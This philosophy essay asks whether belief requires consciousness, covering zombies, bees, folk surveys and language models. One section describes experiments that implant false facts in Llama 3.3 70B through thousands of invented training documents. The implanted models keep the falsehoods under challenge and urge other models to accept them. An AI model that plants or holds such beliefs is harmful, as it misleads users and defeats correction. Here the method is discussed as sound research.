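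A variant of the example shows that experience has some bearing on these judgements. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who behaves exactly as if plaid dungarees were hideous but who, whenever she sees them, secretly feels delight or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Most people would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. A functionalist can explain this hesitation in the case of delight, which is usually evidence of a favourable opinion, but the trumpet is harder to explain. If an irrelevant experience makes people doubt that she has the belief, a functionalist has to explain why she could still have it with no experience at all.

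A zombie's beliefs about itself are more problematic than its beliefs about ordinary things such as shops. In *Believing Zombies*, McGinn asks whether a creature without experience could believe that it is conscious. He assumes for the sake of argument that such a creature can have beliefs, but argues that it couldn't have this one. A scientist might implant the belief in its brain, but McGinn holds that beliefs need grounds, and the creature would find none for this belief. It couldn't even seem to the creature that it was conscious, because if it seems to you that you are experiencing yellow, you are already having an experience. McGinn concludes that a rational creature would drop the belief.

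McGinn concludes that anyone who believes she is conscious must be right. He uses this against philosophers who say that consciousness is an illusion and that people are mistaken in believing they have it. But a creature without this belief would behave differently from a conscious human. It might say that it had no experiences. A zombie in the usual sense can't do this, because it says everything its conscious twin says. It insists that it is conscious and is offended by anyone who doubts it.

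If F1 is right, the state that leads the entity to insist it is conscious looks like a belief that it is conscious, since the state guides reasoning and speech just as the twin's belief does. But McGinn's argument, if correct, shows that this state can't be a belief, so F1 would need an exception for a state that functions like a belief without being one.

A functionalist can resist in at least two ways. One is to question whether every belief needs grounds. In a comment on McGinn's essay, Henry Cohen points out that some people say they believe in God on faith alone. McGinn replies that beliefs are claims to know and that faith isn't belief in the relevant sense. This notion of belief is demanding, since a juror can believe that a witness lied without claiming to know it. The other is to question what "seem" means. It can seem to someone that a train is late, in the sense that she is inclined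 to think so, without any special experience of lateness. A zombie's brain might likewise incline it to think that it is seeing yellow, and this inclination could serve as a poor but effective ground for belief.

David Chalmers has suggested that a zombie couldn't share its twin's beliefs about experience, because the twin's concept of experience depends partly on the experience itself. F1 would then need no exception, since the zombie would have a different belief in place of the twin's, but functional role wouldn't always determine what a belief is about. Neither problem affects the zombie's beliefs about the shop, so a critic who wants to deny it all beliefs needs a further argument that covers those.

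### Bees that learn and navigate

Some animals may come close to being non-conscious believers. Hermanson (2008), in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, suggests that honeybees are "natural zombies" that perceive as people with blindsight do. Bees learn which colours and odours go with food, find their way by landmarks, and can learn to anticipate where a moving feeder will be next.

Michael Tye had argued from abilities like these that bees are conscious. On the theory he defends, an experience is a sensory state that is ready to affect beliefs directly, and a creature has beliefs if inner representations guide it flexibly towards what it needs. Hermanson replies that blindsight involves much of the same learning. After surgeons removed her visual cortex, a monkey called Helen learned to cross a room without bumping into obstacles, and she could aim ahead of a running cockroach when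 she grabbed for it. If such abilities are enough for belief, then blindsight involves belief without visual experience, and the bee's beliefs don't show that it is conscious. If they aren't enough, they don't show that bees have beliefs, which Tye's argument requires.

Hermanson proposes looking for natural blindsight by adapting an experiment by Petra Stoerig and Alan Cowey, who worked with monkeys that had brain damage affecting half of the visual field. When a light flashed in the affected half, the monkeys touched the right place on a screen. In a second task, some trials had no flash, and the monkeys could report this by touching a white square. They touched the square even when a light had flashed in the affected half. Stoerig and Cowey concluded that the monkeys could locate lights they didn't consciously see.

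In the version for bees, a landing pad would light up briefly and the bee would have to land on it to get sugar water. The bee would then have to learn to fly to a blue pad elsewhere if there had been a light and to a yellow pad if there hadn't. Hermanson predicts that a natural zombie would manage the first task and fail the second. A serious weakness in the test is that a bee could also fail the second task only because it is too difficult. Bees may also pass it. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees could learn to choose the arm of a maze that matched a colour they had seen at the entrance, and then did the same with odours.

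Scientific opinion has moved away from Hermanson's view. In 2024 a group of researchers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which states that there is at least a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. Nobody knows whether they do, but people still attribute beliefs to bees. A beekeeper who has moved a feeder may say that the bees think it is still by the gate, and she doesn't need a theory of consciousness to say so.

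Hermanson stays neutral on whether bees have beliefs, since comparing them with blindsighted monkeys doesn't require an answer. On Dretske's account, bees are much better candidates for belief than magnet-carrying bacteria, because they learn by association and use what they learn to navigate. But learning alone may be an easy requirement to meet, since Hermanson notes that a single neuron mediates one kind of odour learning in the bee. Those who think belief requires consciousness can also accept all the experimental findings and say that if bees feel nothing, they only have information about feeders. The findings therefore don't refute the consciousness requirement, though its supporters may have to explain a lot of flexible behaviour without appealing to belief.

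### Asking people

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz studied how people use words like "believe" and "feel" by asking them to rate sentences about a company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences in which the company believed or intended something scored above 6 on average. Sentences in which it felt something scored much lower. "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" scored about 2, though a sentence in which the company was upset about a court ruling scored about 5. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute beliefs and intentions to groups but not experiences.

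This is roughly what we would expect from F3, but other researchers soon questioned it. The two sentences about being upset differ in more than the word "feeling", since only one says what the company is upset about. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery criticised the comparison in 2009, and Adam Arico found in 2010 that people more readily accepted sentences about a group's feelings when those sentences came with more context. In the same year, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian reported that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to attribute experiences to groups. The reluctance that Knobe and Prinz found may therefore depend partly on where people live.

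Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols made a different objection in 2013, arguing that people who say a company believes something often mean that its members do, just as people who say a family has flu mean that its members are ill. If so, "Acme Corp. believes that its profits will rise" attributes beliefs to conscious people and isn't evidence that anyone accepts non-conscious belief. But this reading doesn't fit every case, because a board can announce an expectation that none of its members shares, as the orchard board did when it voted on the conditions for frost.

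Robots avoid this problem because they have no members. Huebner found in another 2010 study that students attributed both beliefs and pains most strongly to humans, but were more willing to attribute beliefs than pains to robots and cyborgs. Their answers varied a great deal, so the pattern is tentative. A much larger survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, published in 2007, collected 2,399 questionnaires comparing 13 characters. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (capacities such as hunger and pain) and agency (capacities such as planning and thought). People rated God high on agency and low on experience, and gave a robot some agency but hardly any experience. The survey didn't cover belief itself, but it suggests that people don't treat thinking and feeling as a single capacity.

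Judgements about zombies may be less trustworthy. In 2021, Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma found that people judged the same imagined being differently depending on whether its description called it a "zombie" or a "duplicate". Film zombies are mindless, and Fischer and Sytsma think readers keep drawing conclusions from the films even after being told that philosophers' zombies behave normally. Schwitzgebel cites their work when he says that intuitions about whether zombies believe anything probably diverge. Someone who denies that a zombie thinks the shop is open may be reacting partly to the zombies she has seen in films.

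Ratings like these are most useful as evidence about what "believe" means. If having experiences were part of its meaning, as having three sides is part of the meaning of "triangle", then "The robot believes the door is locked, although it feels nothing" should sound contradictory. To many people it apparently doesn't. But neither does "The sea is angry, although it feels nothing", because nobody takes "angry" literally there, and ratings of how natural a sentence sounds can't distinguish literal from figurative use. Researchers could ask people whether they would take back the word "believes" if pressed. Even if most wouldn't, they might be wrong about robots, as people were wrong about whales when they sincerely and literally called them fish.

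## Language models as a test of both requirements

If someone asks a language model whether bees can learn colours, it will produce the words of someone who answers, offers reasons, and withdraws the answer when shown better evidence. This makes it the reverse of a dog, which presumably has experiences but can't state anything.

Language models are a more useful test than the frost controller, which fails both requirements. If producing sentences, reasons and retractions is enough to satisfy premise 2, only premise 3 can rule out that language models have beliefs, and only if they aren't conscious. The test therefore depends on the common view that they aren't.

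### What a model does when it answers

Strictly speaking, a large language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, first written in December 2022, Murray Shanahan warned against saying that such a function knows or believes things. The model uses the same procedure to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" as it does to continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Shanahan argued that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. He accepted only that the model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does.

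A chatbot is a larger system built around such a model, and Shanahan thought it at least made sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. He said the simple chatbots of the time had none, because they couldn't check their words against the world. One reply is that learning to predict text about Rwanda may have required the model to represent where Rwanda is. Shanahan answered that the model's inner workings still couldn't be sensitive to truth without access to something outside the text. This seems too strong. Someone who knows Burundi only from books can be right or wrong about where it is, although she could also go and look.

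Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, puts more weight on this ability to go and look. He regrets seeming to deny on metaphysical grounds that models could have beliefs. He meant that "belief" isn't always the appropriate word for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. In his view, the word applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then change what they do, like someone who walks over to a pot and reports that it is empty. Systems that take in images, run programs or control a robot come closer to this, so he thinks the word needs less caution when applied to them. He doesn't list consciousness among these additions, and Dennett didn't include it among his improvements to the thermostat.

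Frankish thinks that chatbots have beliefs but don't assert anything. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the wedding of the novelist Balzac, and it answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he wasn't in Rome that day, and that a fan called Sally who wants to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could predict these answers only by taking the system to believe that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By this standard, which is Dennett's, the system has millions of beliefs, although in another trial it answered that Balzac married in Paris.

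But Dennett's method also attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish finds no need that a chatbot would meet by informing or warning anyone. The only desire he attributes to it is to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player must produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. On this view, a chatbot that writes "Balzac married in Berdychiv" is making a move in a game, as a chess computer does, rather than informing anyone.

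If Frankish is right, premise 2 is false, because the chatbot has beliefs that it can't assert. He doesn't support premise 3 either, since he attributes the chatbot's failure to assert anything to a lack of needs rather than a lack of experience. On his account, a robot that had to cooperate with others to get electricity might make assertions without feeling anything. His argument that the chatbot has a single desire is weaker for systems that do more than chat. He credits people with richer desires because their speech is connected to so much else they do, and a system that repairs a program and then runs it has some of those connections.

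Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from the observation that it understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They say these inferences are reasonable whether or not belief is by nature connected to the other capacities.

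They reject two common objections. The first is that a model is "just autocomplete", to which they reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen but is still worth a hundred dollars. The second is that models make absurd mistakes, to which they reply that children do too, and that aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds because humans forget things. They also deny that people are speaking loosely or pretending when they say ChatGPT understands a question.

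Cappelen and Dever then consider eight things that models supposedly lack:

- a concept of truth
- a connection between words and things
- a body
- justification for what they say
- pleasure and displeasure
- internal models of the world
- meaning that doesn't derive from people
- wellbeing

In some cases they deny that ChatGPT lacks anything that belief requires, arguing for example that it does aim at truth and has evidence for its beliefs. They also discuss reversing the critic's argument, so that if ChatGPT has beliefs, it must have whatever belief requires.

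Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of the book, although someone could use the same reasoning to conclude that ChatGPT is conscious. They consider consciousness too hard, doubt that the word picks out a single thing, and think that work on belief can progress without it, as it has in research on animals. But their first observation is that ChatGPT answers questions, and premise 3 implies that an entity without consciousness only produces the words of an answer. More output from ChatGPT won't settle this disagreement, so the two sides need some other sign that a model is committed to what it says.

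### Looking for commitments

A language model does much more than Brandom's parrot, since it can say what follows from a claim, defend it and take it back. Further tests are whether it keeps its commitments over time and under pressure, and whether they differ from what it says when playing a role.

The first test gives a mixed result. As Frankish explains, the chatbot interface sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, up to some limit, and the model doesn't change. The model can defend a claim it made ten minutes ago because the claim is in the text it receives. In a new conversation it can't, unless the company has added a way to store notes. A woman with severe amnesia can't defend yesterday's claims either, but she did make them. A model does retain what it learned in training, and it will name Paris as the capital of France in any number of conversations.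 This looks more like a standing belief than a commitment that anyone took on.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well false beliefs survive pressure. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. For example, they tried to make it believe that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the right figure is 350°F. They compared three methods:

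- They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- They edited the network directly.
- They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They tested how far each fact's influence spread by giving the model tasks to which it was indirectly relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had received the prompt or the documents generally used the false fact, but direct editing mostly failed. They also told the model that its training had included something false, told it to reason from first principles, and had another model argue with it over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and often argued that the other model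 should accept it.

The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. One limit of the study is that another language model graded the answers, and the researchers discarded those it labelled ambiguous.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the benefits of training without training a new model for each fact. The researchers trained a model to treat facts in a marked part of its prompt as true, using 200 to 500 documents per fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the facts held up less well under several turns of push-back than those implanted by training a separate model on 10,000 documents.

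Firmness alone is a poor test of endorsement, because someone who takes responsibility for a claim should give it up when the objections are good, and the objections in these debates were correct. But the trained model learned its claim from thousands of documents supporting it, so keeping the claim may have been reasonable. A better experiment would challenge the model with both good arguments and mere insistence, and check whether only the good arguments change its answers.

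The comparison between methods helps more with the question of role play. The prompted model resembles the barrister who builds her case on her client's innocence, because it uses the false fact in its work but drops it under questioning. The trained model is more like someone who is mistaken. So playing a part can differ from being wrong even in a system that feels nothing. A sceptic can reply that the helpful assistant is itself a role that companies train models to play, and that there is no person underneath to believe anything. But this wouldn't explain why some of the assistant's claims withstand questioning so much better than others.

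Models still lack one part of what Brandom describes. A model that gives a grower bad advice about frost may apologise, but it has no reputation that it cares about protecting, so she will complain to the company. A defender of premise 3 could support it by arguing that only a being with experience can care about being wrong, though Frankish would say that having needs is enough.

### Three numbers for one proposition

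"The model's confidence" could mean at least three different numbers. Suppose the orchard grower gives a model the evening's weather readings and asks about frost in three ways.

| Number | How she gets it | Result | What a credence of 0.60 would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | She asks for "yes" or "no" and looks up the probability the model gives to "yes" | 0.95 | Close to 1 |
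| Stated confidence | She asks for a percentage | 60% | 60% |
| Odds implied by choices | She offers bets that lose 1 point if there is no frost and gain 2 or 4 points if there is | Accepts the bet that gains 4, declines the one that gains 2 | Accepts both |

The first two numbers can be consistent even though they differ. A forecaster with a credence of 0.60 who must answer "yes" or "no", and always gives the more likely answer, will say "yes" every time. The probability of the answer word measures how likely the model is to write that word, which also depends on its instructions. If the grower tells it to answer "yes" whatever the weather, that probability will be close to 1.

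The second and third numbers do conflict. A bet that gains r points and loses 1 is worth taking if the credence is at least 1/(r + 1), which is 0.33 for a gain of 2 and 0.20 for a gain of 4. The model's choices therefore imply a credence between 0.20 and 0.33, well below the 60% it stated. The model might be cautious about bets, or its words and choices might be unrelated. The grower could find out by repeating the questions on many nights. If the model accepts worse odds on nights when it states higher percentages, both answers probably depend on a single underlying estimate, even if the scales differ. If no such pattern appears, she has no good reason to attribute a single credence to the model.

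Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Across three sets of 500 cases, the models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for three reports of probability and 13 decisions. Some decisions specified a probability above which the model should act, some specified how bad each kind of error was relative to the other, and some were bets. They chose the figures so that a model with a given credence should make the same choice in all three versions.

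Their statistical model assumes that each case has a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, which affects all 16 outputs. For a yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). α and β are fixed for each type of decision, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes action more likely. If α is 1.39 and β is 1, the language model is equally likely to act or not when z is 0.20, and acts with probability 0.75 when z is 0.43. If both figures are five times as large, the threshold remains 0.20, but the model acts almost every time when z is 0.43.

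Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's probability reports and used it to predict the model's decisions on new cases, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the other 15 outputs combined.

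The weaker models often acted only at a higher z when the decision was presented as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though these may not be probabilities.

They also asked whether these beliefs belong to the model or to a particular conversation. For 30 cases in each area, they had two models produce five separate lines of reasoning and state a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two conversations with the same model can therefore reach different degrees of belief from the same evidence, which makes it harder to say who or what would be committed to those beliefs.

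Smolin and Wilder note that the decisions in their study were one-off choices about yes-or-no questions, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. The prompts also asked for reasoning before each answer, so a model could have written out an estimate and then applied the rule it was given. The points in the bets were imaginary, so inferring a credence from the bets assumes that the model chooses as if it wants points.

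If the frost controller had a display and adjustable costs, it would do almost perfectly on a test like this, because a single number controls all its behavior. A good fit is therefore evidence of a state that works like a credence, and the choice between calling it a credence or a stored number is the same as it was for the controller. With language models, the same approach also works for kidney disease, party games and psychology experiments.

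### Competing answers inside a model

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from outputs alone. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They tested a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires a system to form beliefs, act on them and update them by monitoring its own states. To avoid assuming what they wanted to test, they defined belief without mentioning experience, as any representation of a concept that emerges inside the model in response to a prompt.

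The researchers gave the models questions with a known answer and a false rival. One prompt said that George Auriol worked in London and then asked where he worked, although the right answer is Paris. While the model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal state at many points into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced a word in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. The score is the share of points where the true answer is present minus the share where the rival is, so if Paris is present at 50% of the points and London at 20%, the score is 0.30.

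The table gives the median scores for factual questions.

| What the prompt adds | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the rival | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| A statement that the rival is the answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| That statement, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| That statement, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| That statement, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
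| That statement, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Merely mentioning the rival had a much smaller effect than claiming it was correct, and a reliable source had more influence than an unreliable one. The scores were positive when the model's final answer was the true one and negative when it was the rival. To check whether the states caused the answers, the researchers strengthened the representation of the answer the model had not chosen. Across factual questions and a second task about ambiguous pronouns, this moved the model towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A case counted if the balance between the two answers shifted that way, even if the final answer stayed the same.

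The team then tested whether models can monitor these states. Each model was given 30 examples labelled 1, 2 or 3 by how strongly an answer was present inside it, with no explanation of the labels, and then labelled new cases. Guessing would be 33% accurate. On factual questions, Gemma was 42% to 48% accurate and Llama 46% to 54%. On the pronoun task, Llama barely beat chance. When the team added the rival's representation to Gemma's internal state without changing the text, Gemma rated the rival as strongly present in 47% of factual cases, up from 17%. This suggests that its labels depend partly on its own states and not only on the wording of the question.

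These results are better evidence that internal states guide answers than that those states are beliefs. Representing Paris is not the same as representing that Auriol worked in Paris, and a person can have Paris in mind while supposing or denying something about it. The instruction to treat the user as authoritative also lowered the scores at least as much as evidence from a reliable source did. Someone who follows such an instruction may be accepting the claim only for the purpose of the task, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from believing it.

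Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that they don't know how the models use self-monitoring to change their beliefs, that they compared only two answers at a time, and that their method finds only what the model can put into words. They also say that meeting the indicator wouldn't prove that a system is conscious.

### Whether models believe they are conscious

Unlike a zombie, which insists that it is conscious, language models often deny being conscious. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested whether the models' internal states match these denials. They studied eight models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They asked about 50 general questions, such as whether it is true that "you have subjective experiences". They asked each question about the model itself, language models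 in general and humans, and also in negated form. They added questions about emotions and the senses.

They trained classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity after a question, the probability that the true answer is "yes". A classifier might instead learn to predict what the model will say, so they included cases where the model's answer should differ from the true one. In some, they told the model to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. In others, they asked whether it had knowledge that its training encourages it to deny, such as how to make explosives.

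The table shows the average probability of "yes" for the general questions when each model answered without reasoning first. The classifier's estimate is in brackets.

| Model | Are humans conscious? | Are language models? | Are you? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 (0.98) | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.12 (0.07) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.18 (0.16) | 0.22 (0.20) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.78 (0.93) | 0.17 (0.08) | 0.23 (0.06) |

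When Kaiser and Enderby told Qwen3 32B to answer "yes" to everything, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 1, but the classifier's estimate of the probability that the model was conscious stayed below 0.25. The classifier could also detect apparent lies. When the model denied knowing about subjects such as fraud and hacking, which weren't in the training questions, the classifier gave a probability close to 1 that it did know.

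This evidence depends heavily on one of their three classifiers. The other two mostly followed the model's answers, and one rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 when the model was instructed to say "yes". Kaiser and Enderby considered those two less reliable, partly because they were also less accurate on ordinary questions. Some answers also seem to come from misunderstandings. Llama 3.1 70B gave an average probability of 0.58 to having senses such as hearing and touch. Where models reasoned in writing before answering, their reasoning suggests that they often took "you" to mean the user. A prompt that directed the models' attention to themselves raised Qwen's average on the general questions to 0.31, but mainly because Qwen then said "yes" to a few of them.

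McGinn argued that a rational creature without experience would find no grounds for believing that it was conscious. These models seem to fit his description, but their denials may come from the text and feedback they learned from, not from looking for experience and finding none. As Kaiser and Enderby say, a model can be truthful about its sentience and still be wrong. If the denials express real beliefs, their content is close to "I have no experience". Premise 3 implies that anything able to believe this would be conscious, so the belief would be false.

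### When an internal state counts as a belief

Each of these studies uses its own definition of belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is right about things on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs | Kaiser and Enderby's best classifier was fairly accurate on new questions |
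| Coherence | The state is consistent when someone rephrases or negates a claim | In the same study, a high probability for a claim usually went with a low one for its negation |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state represents beliefs on different subjects | Classifiers trained on general knowledge gave similar results on consciousness |
| Use | The state guides what the model does | Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues changed the state and shifted the answers |

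No single condition is enough. A state that recorded how often a sentence appears in books would be quite accurate about geography, since books repeat true statements more often than false ones. Another could record what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories and be perfectly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent, and use the other conditions to narrow them down. They acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations at all.

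Implanted facts help with the problem of accuracy. Slocum and colleagues found that falsehoods implanted by training often had internal representations similar to those of real knowledge, except when they contradicted basic facts about the world. Methods that read these representations therefore seem to detect something closer to what the model treats as true than to what is true. The models' behaviour is also relevant to use, because the false baking temperature affected code and estimates that never mentioned it. Smolin and Wilder found coherence across many kinds of choice, but deliberately left open what internal state, if any, produces it.

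Kaiser and Enderby think their results also support the condition of use. This is doubtful, because they read the models' states without changing them. When they told a model to say "yes", its classifier reading stayed low while its answer changed, so the state wasn't guiding the answer in that case. The experiment that did change internal states is better evidence of use, but it measured the presence of words such as "Paris" and didn't test whether the same states are accurate or coherent. Nobody in these studies has shown that any one internal state meets all four conditions.

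The frost controller's stored probability is accurate enough, coherent and in use, but it concerns only frost, so it fails the condition of uniformity. Language models have states that apply to thousands of subjects. Smithies would still call these states z-liefs if the models feel nothing. But the frost controller was an easy case because it seems too simple to believe anything, and he could not rely on that impression with a language model.

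## Whether the disagreement is about minds or about a word

Suppose Smithies and a functionalist are watching the zombie that turns back from the closed shop. They agree that it feels nothing, and they agree on which brain state sent it out and what it will say if asked. The functionalist says it believed the shop was open, and Smithies says it had only a z-lief. Given this agreement, they may only be using the word "belief" differently.

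In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers notes that people in an argument often care about their subject and not about how a word is used, so they do better to get past the dispute over the word. His method is to ban the word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. If two neighbours argue about whether some water is a pond or a lake, they can drop both words and describe its size and depth instead, and they will probably find nothing left to argue about.

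Without the word "belief", Smithies and the functionalist would still disagree about whether anyone could criticise the zombie's state as unjustified. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality would also deny that the state is about the shop. So a lot of the dispute may be verbal, but not all of it is.

### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel defends superficialism about belief, the view that whether an entity believes something depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe. For a behaviourist, these facts are outward behaviour, including speech. Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have certain experiences and make certain inferences, but he leaves out neurons and the low-level organisation of the mind.

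No single disposition is necessary for a belief. In an example from Schwitzgebel's earlier article, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest, because he is stingy. We excuse the missing offer because Joe still has the other dispositions that go with the belief. We would also excuse it if he had blacked out. But if he understood the guest's question and sincerely answered that he had no beer, we would expect him to lack other dispositions that go with the belief too, and would conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

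A dreamless sleeper's lack of experience is excusable in this way because it ends when she wakes up. No change in circumstances would make a zombie feel surprised or convinced, so its lack of experience is not excusable, and Schwitzgebel would count it as an in-between believer at best.

In-between cases of belief are common among people. Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work has closed. He complains to his wife and plans a detour, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described everything Ben was disposed to do, think and feel, there is nothing more to report about whether he believed the bridge was closed. If that is also true of the zombie, whose dispositions nobody disputes, then no further fact could settle whether it "really" believes anything, just as none could for Ben.

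Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think there is more to report about Ben. He may have stored the news about the bridge and failed to retrieve it while half asleep, or an old belief that the bridge is open may still have controlled his driving. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend this view in debates. Moore and Botterill think he has conflicting beliefs, and that his surroundings determine which one influences him.

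None of these explanations fits the zombie, which uses what it has stored and has no more conflicting beliefs than its human twin. Someone who identifies beliefs with stored representations therefore has no obvious reason to call the zombie an in-between case. Schwitzgebel calls it one only because he counts experience as part of the pattern, and he counts experience because people care about it. For example, a woman may want to know what her friend thinks of her new boyfriend's plaid dungarees partly because she wonders what the friend is silently thinking, even if the friend would never say it.

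### Schmelief and belief*

Schwitzgebel doesn't think inner structure matters in the same way. In his example, Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, because of his unusual inner structure, only "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel suggests the word "lululieve" for what they share, and concludes that this is what "believe" meant all along, or should have meant.

We can make a similar argument about zombies. If Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous and her zombie twin only z-lieves it, a shop assistant deciding what to show them needs a word for what they have in common. Schwitzgebel can answer that people care whether Trina's twin feels anything, whereas they don't care how Jordan's brain is organised. This is a good reason to have a word for the difference. But people would still need one for the similarity, and the argument doesn't settle which of the two words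 should be "belief".

Schwitzgebel provides a word for the similarity himself. Belief*, pronounced "belief-star", is what remains of belief without any commitment to consciousness. A language model believes* a proposition P if, roughly:

- it consistently gives P, or something close to it, as its answer to direct questions
- it often writes P when P is relevant to something else it is writing
- it rarely denies P, claims not to know it, or denies what obviously follows from it
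- it usually draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the atomic numbers and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought the models of that time probably had no belief* about this element's position, but might well have a belief* that Paris is the capital of France. He deliberately left the criteria for belief* vague, because an ascription of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues trained into a model seem to meet most of these criteria.

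The word is especially convenient for robots that move among people. Suppose a nurse's robot assistant leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. When the robot returns to that drawer, people will naturally say it thinks the pills are still there. They will be even more inclined to say so if it then asks whether somebody has moved them. Schwitzgebel expects people to find the asterisk too awkward to pronounce and just say "believes". Eventually, asking whether robots really believe anything may seem like a philosopher's quibble.

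He is clear that this would be a change in the word's meaning, so even if he is right, the change wouldn't refute the argument that non-conscious entities can't believe. In 1900 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Someone who said then that every computer had a mother was right, and she didn't become wrong when people started using the word for machines.

### Whether there is a further fact

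*Defending Minimal Non-Realism* is Posłajko's reply to critics of his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), in which he argued that beliefs exist but aren't "real" in a stronger sense. He accepts that people have beliefs, and that it is often true to say so. But he denies that beliefs form a natural kind, a category whose members share many properties beyond those in its definition. He compares them to heads of state, which exist and which diplomats need as a category to follow protocol. But some heads of state are nearly dictators and others only attend ceremonies, so there is little to discover about them as a group.

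Posłajko borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim, or may plunge in because she likes cold water. Posłajko infers that we learn very little about her from knowing she has the belief, beyond what she is likely to say about the sea. This seems too pessimistic, because people usually also know something about each other's tastes, and can predict a lot from beliefs and tastes together.

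Posłajko also thinks ordinary speakers make a mistake about belief. They decide what someone believes from how she acts, then assume that an inner state with that content caused her actions. Schwitzgebel isn't convinced that they assume this. People say that someone stayed on the beach because she believed the sea was cold, but they also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. Posłajko considers the causal reading simpler, since it gives "because" the same meaning in psychology as in most other explanations.

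In *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Zawidzki is more optimistic about belief. He treats having a particular belief as a social role, like motherhood. Such a role makes people predictable because their communities hold them to it. The frost controller has no such role, because nobody holds it to anything. A language model might have one, whether or not it was conscious, if people held it to its statements. Posłajko thinks the role has too little content to support many predictions.

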